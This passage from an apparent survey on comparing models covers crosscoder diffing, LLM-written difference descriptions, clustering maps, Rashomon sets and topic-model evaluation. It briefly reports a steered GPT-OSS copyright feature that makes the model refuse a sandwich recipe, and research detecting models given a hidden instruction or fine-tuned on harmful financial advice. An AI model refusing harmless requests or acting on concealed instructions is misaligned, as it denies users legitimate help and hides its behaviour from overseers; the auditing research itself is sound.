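f(j, x) is the strength of feature j, which is the same in both formulas. The directions d(j) show how each model represents the feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to reproduce both models' activations while keeping few features active. If feature j has a long direction in the chat model and a direction of length zero in the base model, it seems to exist only in the chat model.

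Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B using the original training method, which penalizes the lengths of the directions. When a feature has only a small role in the base model, removing its base direction can lower the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also store one shared concept as two features, one for each model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in the same direction.

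To find such errors, they calculated how well each feature explains the activations of both models. They looked for the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations, and took the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reproduced and the part it missed, because each reveals a different kind of error. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model failed the check.

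Another training method, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features and does not penalize length, largely avoided the problem. The chat-only features it found included one for false statements by the user and several for different kinds of refusal. About 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. For the first few words of a reply, the more specific half reduced this gap by 50% and the less specific half by only 6%. But over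 whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its dictionary of features did. A crosscoder's list of features is therefore an incomplete account of how two models differ.

Crosscoders can also compare more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used them to follow features through successive snapshots of a model taken during its original training.

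### Crosscoders for unrelated models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) extended the method to models with different architectures. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features, because these help to reproduce both models at once. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) had found that the features it does produce exclusively for one model often respond to several unrelated things. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into one part for each model and one part for both. On artificial data with 102 known exclusive concepts, their version recovered more of them than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually also gave more false positives.

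They used it to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which the two companies trained separately on different data. To find out what a feature does, they strengthened or weakened it while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Strengthening one Qwen feature produced text that resembled Chinese Communist Party propaganda, and weakening it made the model's answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful. They also found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism.

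Both features passed a test that doesn't use the crosscoder's dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models with the feature. A language model compared the texts they produced and gave both features the highest score for exclusivity. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared with all three training seeds they tried, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared with only two.

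Earlier work had led the researchers to look for political features, but they did not expect the copyright feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when they compared it with a DeepSeek model. The feature controlled refusals over copyright, and strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model also had a Chinese Communist Party feature, but this isn't independent confirmation, because DeepSeek had built the model from a Qwen3-8B model.

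Most features in the exclusive parts of the dictionary did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to investigate further. An exclusive feature also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept, since Llama may well represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions in some other way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

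### Descriptions written by a language model

A simpler approach is to give two models the same prompts and ask a third model how their replies differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares an improved version of this approach with a method based on sparse autoencoders. Both used replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

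In the language-model method, a model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar ones, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence. In the autoencoder method, a separate model reads all the replies, and a sparse autoencoder picks out features that are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's. A language model then describes these features.

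Kempf and colleagues tested the descriptions on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, a language model acting as judge decided whether the described behaviour was stronger in the first model's reply, stronger in the second's, or in neither. If c is the number of pairs in which the judge picked the model named in the description, w the number in which it picked the other one, and n the total, then

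frequency = (c + w)/n

accuracy = c/(c + w)

For example, one description attributed harmful advice to a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The behaviour appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but it came from the fine-tuned model every time (an accuracy of 100%).

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, and language models rated their descriptions about equally interesting. They often found the same behaviour but described it differently:

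| Models compared | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and the version fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions |
| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Uses tables to organize information | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters |

A count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% in the later Gemini version. Google has not published enough about the two versions to show how much training data they share.

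Kempf and colleagues also compared a Gemma model with a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this difference because the assumption almost never affected the replies to these prompts. A method that examines activations might have found it.

This approach needs models that write text, so it cannot be used on LDA. But the comparison suggests that a language model can summarize many small differences about as well as a more technical method. A researcher could therefore give a language model the pairs or groups of reviews that two topic models arrange differently, and ask it to summarize the differences.

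### Putting the difference into words

Each of these methods produces examples or features that someone still has to describe, and the description depends on how that person interprets them. One reader might say that Model 1 groups the four reviews by genre, while another might say it groups them by whether the albums are instrumental or vocal. If both jazz albums are instrumental and both rap albums are vocal, the two descriptions fit equally well.

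Using a language model for this step doesn't remove the viewpoint. Kondapaneni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to describe some of their RDX grids, and judged its descriptions clear, reasonable and helpful. But their prompt listed the images' categories, such as the maple species, which may have steered the descriptions toward differences between species. In their study of visual concepts, ChatGPT-4o described the barbell example much as they had, with people lifting weights in one set of images and mostly equipment in the other. Such agreement makes it less likely that a description reflects one reader's quirks, but two readers can miss the same thing.

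*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's labels with people's more systematically. The paper studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and sorted the sentences in these steps into categories. For one reasoning model, 14 of the 15 category labels written by the language model matched a label written by a person.

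Other checks use a description to make predictions. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave a language model the description of a feature and asked it to identify the texts in which the feature was active, which it did correctly about 88% of the time. This tests whether the description fits the texts, while steering tests what the feature does. For instance, an automatic label for one GPT-OSS feature was "OpenAI", but strengthening the feature made the model write that it was ChatGPT, so Jiralerspong and Bricken called it a ChatGPT identity feature.

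ModelDiff provides a particularly direct test by adding the named feature to images and measuring how the networks' predictions change. For the group of yellow birds, CLIP suggested the words "yellow", "canary" and "lemon". A plain yellow patch was enough to change the predictions, which supports "yellow" over the other two.

Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the whole difference between a base model and its reasoning version. They found a direction in the base model for each category of reasoning step. The base model then wrote the answers, and wherever the two models predicted different next words, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add. With reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, this recovered about 76% of the gap in performance on mathematics problems. With those trained on examples written by another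 model, it recovered only 11%, so the categories left out most of what had changed. Even the 76% doesn't come from the categories alone, because the method still relied on the reasoning model to determine when to use them.

That test relies on problems with correct answers, and there is no single correct way to group album reviews. But a researcher can still test a description of how two topic models differ by giving readers the description and some new pairs of reviews, then asking them to predict which model places each pair closer together. The models' distance tables show whether each prediction is right.

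More than one description may pass such a test, so the new reviews should include some that would be grouped differently under each description. To choose between "genre" and "instrumental or vocal" for Model 1, the researcher could add a review of a jazz singer's album. If the model places it near the other jazz reviews, genre is the better description.

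## Working with many models instead of one

A researcher can describe how two topic models differ by reading the reviews they arrange differently. Ninety models form 4,005 pairs, which is too many to examine this way. But the structural distances between the models also form a distance table, which a program can turn into a map where each model is a point and models that arrange the reviews similarly are close together. The researcher can then focus on a few models that are far apart.

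Multidimensional scaling draws the map by positioning the points so that the distances between them match those in the table as closely as possible. You could reconstruct a rough map of a country in the same way from a table of distances between its towns.

### A map of clusterings

Grimmer and King (2011), in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*, drew such a map for clusterings, which are ways of sorting documents into groups. Statisticians have invented many clustering methods, each with its own mathematical definition of a good grouping. Grimmer and King argue that nobody can tell in advance which method will give a particular researcher a useful grouping. It also isn't realistic to look through every possible grouping, because even the White House biographies of the 13 presidents from Roosevelt to Obama can be grouped in 27,644,437 ways.

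Their procedure has six steps:

1. Turn each document into a list of word counts, after reducing words to their stems and dropping very rare and very common ones. About 3,500 stems usually remain.
2. Run every published clustering method that someone other than its inventor has used on text, and many others besides. For a moderately large collection, this takes about 15 minutes.
3. Calculate the distance between every two clusterings.
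4. Use these distances to place the clusterings on a two-dimensional map.
5. Fill the gaps on the map with averages of nearby clusterings.
6. Let the researcher move a cursor across the map and watch the groups change.

For the third step, they use the variation of information, which works even if two clusterings have different numbers of groups. If C and C′ are the clusterings, then

VI(C, C′) = H(C) + H(C′) − 2I(C, C′)

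H(C) = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

I(C, C′) = Σ p(k, k′) log₂( p(k, k′) / (p(k) p′(k′)) )

Here p(k) is the share of documents in group k of the first clustering, p′(k′) is the share in group k′ of the second, and p(k, k′) is the share in both. H(C) measures how uncertain we are about which group a randomly chosen document belongs to. I(C, C′) measures how much knowing a document's group in one clustering tells us about its group in the other. The variation of information is the uncertainty that remains about each clustering once we know the other.

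For example, one of the presidential clusterings separates Reagan and the two Bushes from everyone else, and another separates the presidents up to Carter from those after him. They differ only in where they put Clinton and Obama, and the distance between them is 0.93 bits. The largest possible distance for 13 documents is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits.

Grimmer and King derive the measure from three axioms:

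1. The distance depends on the number of pairs of documents that one clustering puts together and the other separates.
2. It doesn't depend on the number of documents if the number of groups stays the same.
3. It runs from 0 to log k, where k is the number of groups.

These axioms describe the measure only approximately, as the four album reviews from the earlier examples show. Two are about jazz and two about rap, and each genre has one favourable and one hostile review.

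| Clusterings compared | Pairs treated differently | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| By genre and by verdict | 4 | 2 bits |
| By genre and all in one group | 4 | 1 bit |
| By genre and each review alone | 2 | 1 bit |
| All in one group and each review alone | 6 | 2 bits |

The first two rows have the same number of pairs but different distances, so the distance can't depend on that number alone. Genre and verdict are also 2 bits apart, although each clustering has two groups and log₂ 2 is 1. The proof in the supplement, *A General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering Methodology* (2010), relies on more specific properties. One of them sets the distance between k equal groups and a single large group to log k.

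Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, had already derived the variation of information from similar properties and shown that changing some of those properties leads to other measures, including one that simply counts pairs. By that measure, the grouping by genre is as far from the grouping by verdict as from a single large group. Meilă concludes that looking for one best measure is probably meaningless, so the choice of distance is another modelling decision.

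A flat map can't show all these distances correctly. Genre and verdict are 2 bits apart, and the single large group is 1 bit from each, so it has to go exactly halfway between them. The clustering with each review alone is also 1 bit from both, so it has to go in the same place. But those two clusterings are 2 bits apart. Grimmer and King therefore use a version of multidimensional scaling that gives priority to small distances. It minimizes the sum, over all pairs of clusterings, of

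(distance on the map − VI)² / VI

An error of 0.1 counts ten times as much when the true distance is 0.2 as when it is 2. Neighbours on the map are therefore more likely to be truly similar, while long distances are less reliable.

To fill a gap on the map, the program counts how many existing clusterings put each pair of documents together, giving more weight to clusterings closer to the chosen spot. It then groups the documents according to these weighted totals. Grimmer and King usually began by examining four to six widely separated spots, then explored the area around the most promising one. They advise against preferring a crowded part of the map, since crowding shows only that many existing methods give similar results.

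### Testing the map on political texts

The main test of a clustering, for Grimmer and King, is whether its user finds it helpful. They also wanted tests that their method could fail, so they compared it with categories that other people had made by hand. They used three collections:

- 200 press releases by Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, which his office had sorted into 24 categories
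- 213 sentences and parts of sentences from George W. Bush's 2002 State of the Union address, which researchers had sorted by policy topic
- 250 Reuters news stories, which the agency had sorted into 22 categories

For each collection, Grimmer and King picked one clustering from their map, with about as many groups as the hand-made version. People who didn't know where the documents came from then rated how similar pairs of documents were on a three-point scale. The score was the average rating for pairs from the same group minus the average for pairs from different groups. The clustering from the map scored higher than the hand-made categories in all three collections.

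In the Bush address, the largest group in the chosen clustering contained statements about the September 11 attacks. Many of these had no immediate policy content, so the hand-made scheme had put them under "other".

The ratings don't show that the hand-made categories were worse for their original purpose. Lautenberg's staff probably wanted visitors to find press releases on a subject, which is different from making any two documents in a category look alike.

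A second test involved two scholars who had spent months reading their own collections, one on immigration and the other on media coverage of genetic testing. Each compared six clusterings, two from the map and four from existing methods, and judged which one in each pair was more informative. In both cases, one of the clusterings from the map beat all five others. The other map clustering came fourth for the immigration documents. If the scholars had chosen at random, a clustering from the map would have come first in both tests about one time in nine, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

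Grimmer and King chose the clusterings from the map themselves in all these tests. They see this as a handicap, because the raters and scholars would probably have chosen clusterings they liked better. But Grimmer and King also invented the method and spent about an hour selecting the clusterings for each scholar, so the tests don't show how well someone new to the method would do.

Grimmer and King also used the map to find a new category of political speech. In 1974, the political scientist David Mayhew proposed that members of Congress seek re-election in three ways: claiming credit, advertising themselves and taking positions. Grimmer and King found all three in Lautenberg's press releases. They also found a group of releases that insulted or mocked Republicans, including one that called them "Chicken Hawks", and named this category "partisan taunting". The group appeared throughout one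 region of the map, so a researcher could have discovered it from many clusterings.

Grimmer and King then checked whether the category was useful beyond this one senator. They had three assistants sort 500 press releases by hand, then used these to estimate statistically that 27% of all 64,033 releases senators issued from 2005 to 2007 were taunts. They also predicted that senators would taunt more in states where their own party was strong, because fewer voters there would be offended. The data supported this for both parties.

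Grimmer and King say it makes no sense to ask whether the new set of categories is true. But the claim about safe states could have been false, and they tested it on far more documents than they had drawn it from.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even with a score, it may not be clear which model to interpret. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and drew different conclusions about how nature works.

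Suppose two models are trained to identify the genre of album reviews, and the words "jazz" and "saxophone" both appear in every jazz review and in no others. One model can identify jazz reviews by the first word and the other by the second. Both would be perfectly accurate, but we would draw different conclusions from them about what makes a review a jazz review.

A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform about equally well. *VAR* (2025) notes that researchers can now list every member of this set for decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions, and for one other family of models. This lets them check whether a variable is important in all good models or only in the one they trained. For neural networks, they can only sample the set.

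Chak and Anderson, in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, describe a way to look for very different members deliberately. They train a new network to predict well while penalizing it for resembling earlier ones, by minimizing

prediction error + α × Σ 1/(1 + δ(θᵢ, θ_new))

The sum runs over the earlier models θᵢ, δ is a distance between models, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty falls as the new model moves away from the earlier ones.

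They tried this on METABRIC, a set of genetic data from about 2,000 breast tumours. First they trained ten ordinary networks as a baseline and listed the 25 most important genes in each, ranked by their input weights. The ten lists contained 65 different genes, nine of which were on every list. A researcher who trained only these networks might well conclude that the nine genes were essential.

Chak and Anderson then trained three more networks. The penalty discouraged each from relying on the top genes of one older network and of any new networks trained before it. The three resulting lists shared no genes, so they contained 75 in total. The new networks classified 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6% of the test cases correctly, compared with an average of 80.4% for the baseline.

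Of the 75 genes on the new lists, 26 were also on at least one of the ten baseline networks' lists and 49 were on none, although the paper's conclusion calls the new lists "entirely disjoint" from the baseline ones. The third network is also a doubtful alternative because it did much worse on a second training goal, which was to rely on few genes. Its penalty was 2.06, compared with about 0.29 for the baseline networks, so its top 25 genes may leave out much of what it uses.

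The results are good evidence against treating the genes on one network's list as the ones that matter. They don't show that the networks found different biological mechanisms, because genes that are active together can stand in for one another, like "jazz" and "saxophone". If the networks' tables of distances between patients match, the networks have probably found the same pattern through different genes.

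### Mapping language models by their answers

Companies often let outsiders use a language model only by sending it questions, which rules out comparing activations. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, map models from their answers alone. They ask every model the same m questions, convert each answer into an embedding with a single separate model, and average the embeddings if a model has answered a question several times. This gives each model a table X with one row per question. The distance between models i and j is

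D(i, j) = (1/m) ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖

The bars again stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same embedding model produced all the tables, so their columns match and the tables can be subtracted directly. Multidimensional scaling then turns the distances into a map called the data kernel perspective space.

In one test, Helm and colleagues used a question with no correct answer, "Was RA Fisher great?" Ronald Fisher was one of the most influential statisticians in history and an advocate of eugenics. They made 550 versions of one Llama 2 model, each with its own sentence placed before every question. Half of the sentences were about Fisher's work in statistics and half about his involvement in eugenics. When they mapped the versions using 100 other questions about Fisher, the two halves separated clearly. A version's nearest neighbour on the map also helped to predict how often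 it would answer "yes" to the original question, and the predictions improved with more questions and more versions.

They also mapped 58 language models, many of them fine-tuned or merged from others in the group. With enough questions, a model's nearest neighbour on the map predicted the toxicity or bias of the model's answers better than its known relatives did.

The map depends heavily on the questions. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of a model on questions and answers from a website, including material about politics for half of them. Ten questions on politics separated the two halves about as well as 50 on unrelated topics.

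Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, worked out how many questions such a task needs. Suppose the models differ in r relevant ways, and a randomly chosen question has a probability ρ of revealing nothing about any particular one of them. With enough models whose group is already known, the probability that the map is useless for telling the groups apart is at most about

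r × ρᵐ

If there is one relevant difference and 70% of questions don't reveal it, this limit is 2.8% for 10 questions and less than 0.1% for 20.

They also developed a way to find informative questions without knowing the subject in advance. It looks for questions on which the same pairs of models tend to give different answers. This worked in three tests, including one in which half of the models had a hidden instruction to favour natural, time-tested remedies. But in each test, the researchers had built the models to differ mainly in one respect. In a more varied collection, the main difference could be one that doesn't interest the researcher, such as the length of the answers, and the chosen questions might reveal little about the differences that do.

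Another approach measures the probability that each model gives to a fixed set of texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) did this for more than a thousand models. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) mapped 552 models by how much a prompt x changes the probability of a response y:

log p(y|x) − log p(y)

This works without having the models write anything or using a separate model to embed their answers, but it needs access to the models' probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

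### One representative, several models or an average

Once a researcher has a map, they can use the collection in three main ways. Stine and Deitrick suggest either choosing a model that represents the consensus or removing near-duplicates and keeping every distinct model. A researcher can also average the models.

These choices can lead to very different results. In the earlier example with three models of four reviews, Models 1 and 3 grouped the reviews by genre and Model 2 grouped them by verdict. Model 3 has the highest average correlation with the other two, so it is the natural representative, but choosing it leaves out the grouping by verdict. Keeping the distinct models means keeping Model 2 and either Model 1 or Model 3, which preserves both groupings.

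If the researcher keeps Models 1 and 2 and averages their distances, the result is as follows:

| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

In the average, reviews that share a genre are about as close as reviews that share a verdict. This is a reasonable measure of overall similarity, but it no longer shows that the reviews could be grouped in two clear ways. For this reason, Grimmer and King reject averaging over a whole collection and average only clusterings that are already close together on the map.

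Averaging makes more sense when the differences between models are accidental, as they are between copies of a model trained with different seeds. The usual distance between such copies can also help decide which models are distinct. If two models are no farther apart than that, there is little reason to keep both.

A representative model is useful when someone needs a single arrangement, for instance to organize a website. But the choice of representative depends on which models the researcher has trained. Adding ten more models that group by verdict would make one of them the representative, although the reviews would be the same. For a historian who wants to know how a collection can be read, keeping the distinct models is usually best, even though it means more reading.

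### Adding up all plausible views

Stine and Deitrick take the idea of keeping several models to its limit. They suggest that the full meaning of a set of objects is approximately the collection of structures that appear from all plausible perspectives:

f(S | R) ≈ { f(S | θR, d) : θ ∈ Θ, d ∈ D }

S is again the set of objects and R the original data. Θ is now a collection of ways to represent the data, and D is a collection of relation measures. The approximation should improve as both collections grow. Stine and Deitrick accept that a complete description may be impossible. Even a researcher who had all the structures would have to choose a structural distance to relate them to one another.

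An obvious objection is that the result depends on someone's decision about which views are plausible. If we admitted every possible model, the collection would contain all 27,644,437 groupings of the 13 presidential biographies, because a programmer could write a program to produce any grouping, if necessary by looking up each president's name in a list. Thirteen recipes would give the same number, so we can learn about the texts only if the collection leaves some groupings out.

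Researchers decide what to leave out in several ways. Grimmer and King started from methods that other researchers had published and let the user judge the results. A Rashomon set includes every model whose error is close to the minimum, so it requires a score. Stine and Deitrick ask for perspectives that are "internally reasonable" and differ from one another, but they give no test for either condition. All of these rules depend on somebody's judgement about what makes a model good.

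A large collection can also be narrow. Grimmer and King's clustering methods all worked from counts of word stems, although their procedure allows other representations. Word counts ignore word order, so none of these methods can distinguish two sentences that use the same words in a different order, even if their meanings are opposite. Adding a hundred more methods that use the same counts wouldn't help. Grimmer and King note that the most valuable new methods would fill empty areas of the map.

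The objection is much less damaging to the more modest claim that researchers learn more from several reasonable views than from one. A researcher doesn't need a complete list of plausible views to see that a collection is missing one. Scholars defend both Tylor's and Durkheim's definitions of religion, so a set of religion classifiers that all follow Tylor is incomplete, however many there are. If music critics often care whether a review is favourable and none of the ninety topic models groups reviews that way, the researcher has a reason to add a different kind of model.

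## How contrast differs from scoring against a benchmark

A researcher who has trained ninety topic models on the same album reviews could score each one on a benchmark, a fixed test with a metric that turns a model's results into a number. Or the researcher could measure the distances between the models, as Stine and Deitrick did. The two procedures need different materials and produce different results:

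| | Benchmark | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Test cases, answers or human judgements to compare with, and a metric | Objects that every model can represent, a relation measure, a structural distance and at least two models |
| Result for 90 models | 90 scores, which put the models in order | 4,005 distances, which put the models on a map |
| Question | Which model comes closest to the chosen answers? | Which models arrange the objects differently, and by how much? |

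We can also think of a benchmark score as a distance. Suppose an editor has sorted the reviews by genre. This sorting gives a distance table, with 0 for two reviews in the same genre and 1 for two in different genres. A model scores well if its grouping is close to the editor's. The benchmark measures how far each model is from the editor's grouping, but not how far the models are from one another.

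The scores do put limits on that second distance. If two classifiers have accuracies a and b on the same test, the share d of test cases that they label differently must satisfy

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can therefore differ on at most a fifth of the cases, though they may also agree on every case. Two with 99% accuracy can differ on at most 2%, so contrasting them would add little if everyone accepts the labels.

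A benchmark has practical advantages. It can score a single model, and that score stays the same when somebody trains another one. A contrast describes a model only in relation to a comparison set, so adding models to that set can change the description.

### A metric is also a modelling decision

Choosing a model by its score lets the metric influence the result. Stine and Deitrick compare performance measures to a selection pressure. The same objects can be arranged in many ways, and the arrangements that suit the measure survive.

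The earlier example with four album reviews shows how strong this effect can be. Model 1 groups the reviews by genre, and Model 2 groups them by verdict. A simple metric is the share of reviews whose nearest neighbour has the same label. With genre labels, Model 1 scores 100% and Model 2 scores 0%. Switching to verdict labels reverses the scores, although the reviews and the models are the same.

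Stine and Deitrick recommend comparing metrics with each other to see how their effects differ. One way is to find the best model according to each metric and measure the structural distance between these models. If they are no farther apart than two copies of the same model with different seeds, the choice of metric hardly matters for that collection. If they are far apart, the researcher needs some other reason to prefer one metric.

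They also suggest, but haven't tested, that large language models could become more alike because their developers use the same performance measures, even if the models differ in other ways.

### Likelihood and the sense people make of topics

Developers of topic models originally judged them by how well they predicted new documents (held-out likelihood). In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether models with a better likelihood also had topics that made more sense to people. They compared LDA, its predecessor pLSI, and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

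They gave people two tasks:

- **Word intrusion:** People saw a topic's five most probable words and one word from another topic, in random order, and had to find the word that didn't belong. This is easy for "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow".
- **Topic intrusion:** People saw the title and opening of a document with four topics. Three were the document's most probable topics, and people had to find the fourth, which the model considered improbable.

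Eight people did each task. In one LDA topic, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

The correlated topic model had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of document collection and number of topics. It came first in five of the six on a related measure, based on how highly a model ranks the words that occur in a document. But it generally did worst on the human tasks. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave the held-out words about 4% more probability than LDA did, but its topics were no easier to understand.

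Chang and colleagues found that models with better likelihood often had less interpretable topics. They compared only nine models per collection, so this is weak evidence for a general trade-off, but it is much better evidence that likelihood can't replace human judgement. The word task may have been unfair to the correlated topic model, because the intruder word sometimes came from a closely related topic. Likelihood is still a reasonable metric if the goal is to predict words.

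### Automated coherence

Many developers then switched to coherence scores, which use word counts to estimate whether a topic's top words belong together. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words v and w, it is

NPMI(v, w) = log( P(v, w) / (P(v) P(w)) ) / (−log P(v, w))

P(v, w) is the probability that both words occur in the same short stretch of text, usually ten words long. The result is 1 if the words always occur together and 0 if they occur together only as often as chance predicts. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and they occur together in 0.5%, the result is 0.74. A topic's score combines the results for all pairs of its top words.

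Earlier studies had found that NPMI agreed with human judgements of older topic models, and developers then used it for newer neural ones. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence, but none included a systematic human evaluation.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic. One neural model, D-VAE, clearly had the highest NPMI. People found intruders more easily in D-VAE's topics but gave higher ratings to LDA's. The researchers also repeatedly drew two random sets of topics, treated them as the output of two models, and checked whether the automated scores and the human judgements differed between the sets. Even with the best automated scores, about a fifth of the significant differences in score had no matching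 difference in the human judgements.

Some of the topics with the largest disagreements help to explain this:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

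The first topic consists of abbreviations from financial reports. They often occur together, which raises NPMI, but few people know them. The second topic comes from property listings in the *New York Times*. A reader of the newspaper might recognize it at once, but someone who sees only the words might not understand how taxes and bedrooms are related.

The second topic also shows a problem with the human tests. The people Hoyle and colleagues recruited online were not experts on the collection, so their ratings also reflect a particular viewpoint. Removing the answers of people who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's results, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

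### A test based on how people use topics

A researcher who uses a topic model typically reads some documents from a topic, decides what they have in common, and applies that category to other documents. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, turned this into a test:

1. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and writes a label for it.
2. The person rates how well each of seven other documents fits the label, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model considers some of these typical of the topic and others not.
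3. The person ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The score is Kendall's τ, which compares the person's order with the model's:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Seven documents form 21 pairs. If the person and the model put 18 of them in the same order and three in the opposite order, τ is 0.71.

One study tested eight topics from each of three models, LDA and the newer CTM and BERTopic, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of US bills. LDA did at least as well as the two newer models. NPMI did not help rank the topics, because its correlations with the human results were between −0.18 and 0.01.

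Hoyle and colleagues also had language models do the tasks. When judging individual documents, the best models agreed with people about as well as another person did. They were less reliable at ranking whole topics, though a single human annotator wasn't much better. These models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But a language model replaces only one annotator, and disagreement between several annotators is a useful sign that something is wrong with a topic.

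The cause of such disagreement isn't always clear. Hoyle and colleagues attribute it mainly to poor topics. To check this, they measured agreement on how well documents fitted groups based on Wikipedia's own categories. Agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for the models' topics. For the models' topics on the bills, it was only 0.31 to 0.37, but they didn't run the same check there, so the topics may have been worse or the bills may leave more room for interpretation. A researcher would face the same uncertainty with album reviews.

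The test doesn't require people to agree on categories in advance. People write their labels after seeing each model's topics, so a model with topics based on genre and one with topics based on verdict could both score well. Like Grimmer and King's tests with human raters, the test can therefore show that several different groupings make sense to people. Contrasting the models would also show how different those groupings are.

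### Ground truths made by experts

One objection is that researchers have given up on correct answers too quickly. In *Ground Truths for the Humanities*, Oortwijn, van den Berg and Betti (2020) argue that experts can construct a ground truth (a set of answers to test a model against) in any field where expert knowledge exists. In their method, experts describe a concept as a network of relations between terms, then turn this description into instructions for annotating passages. Researchers can then check whether a model's output matches the annotations.

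In *Expert Concept-Modeling Ground Truth Construction for Word Embeddings Evaluation in Concept-Focused Domains*, Betti, Reynaert and colleagues (2020) used this kind of procedure to build a ground truth for the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Oortwijn and colleagues accept that humanities scholars define concepts in several valid ways, but argue that scientists' definitions are interpretations too. Interpretations in the humanities still have to fit the text, and some are better than others because they explain it better. Researchers can therefore test a model against the best interpretation available, as scientists often do.

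This is convincing for a question such as what Quine meant by a term, because passages in his work can count against an answer. It is less convincing for the question of what counts as religion, because followers of Tylor and Durkheim can agree about everything a text describes and still disagree about whether it is religious.

If experts built a ground truth for each definition, they would also be useful for a contrast. Each ground truth would have its own distance table, so a researcher could place both on the map with the models and see which models are close to Tylor's definition, which are close to Durkheim's, and which are far from both.

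### Scoring against several viewpoints

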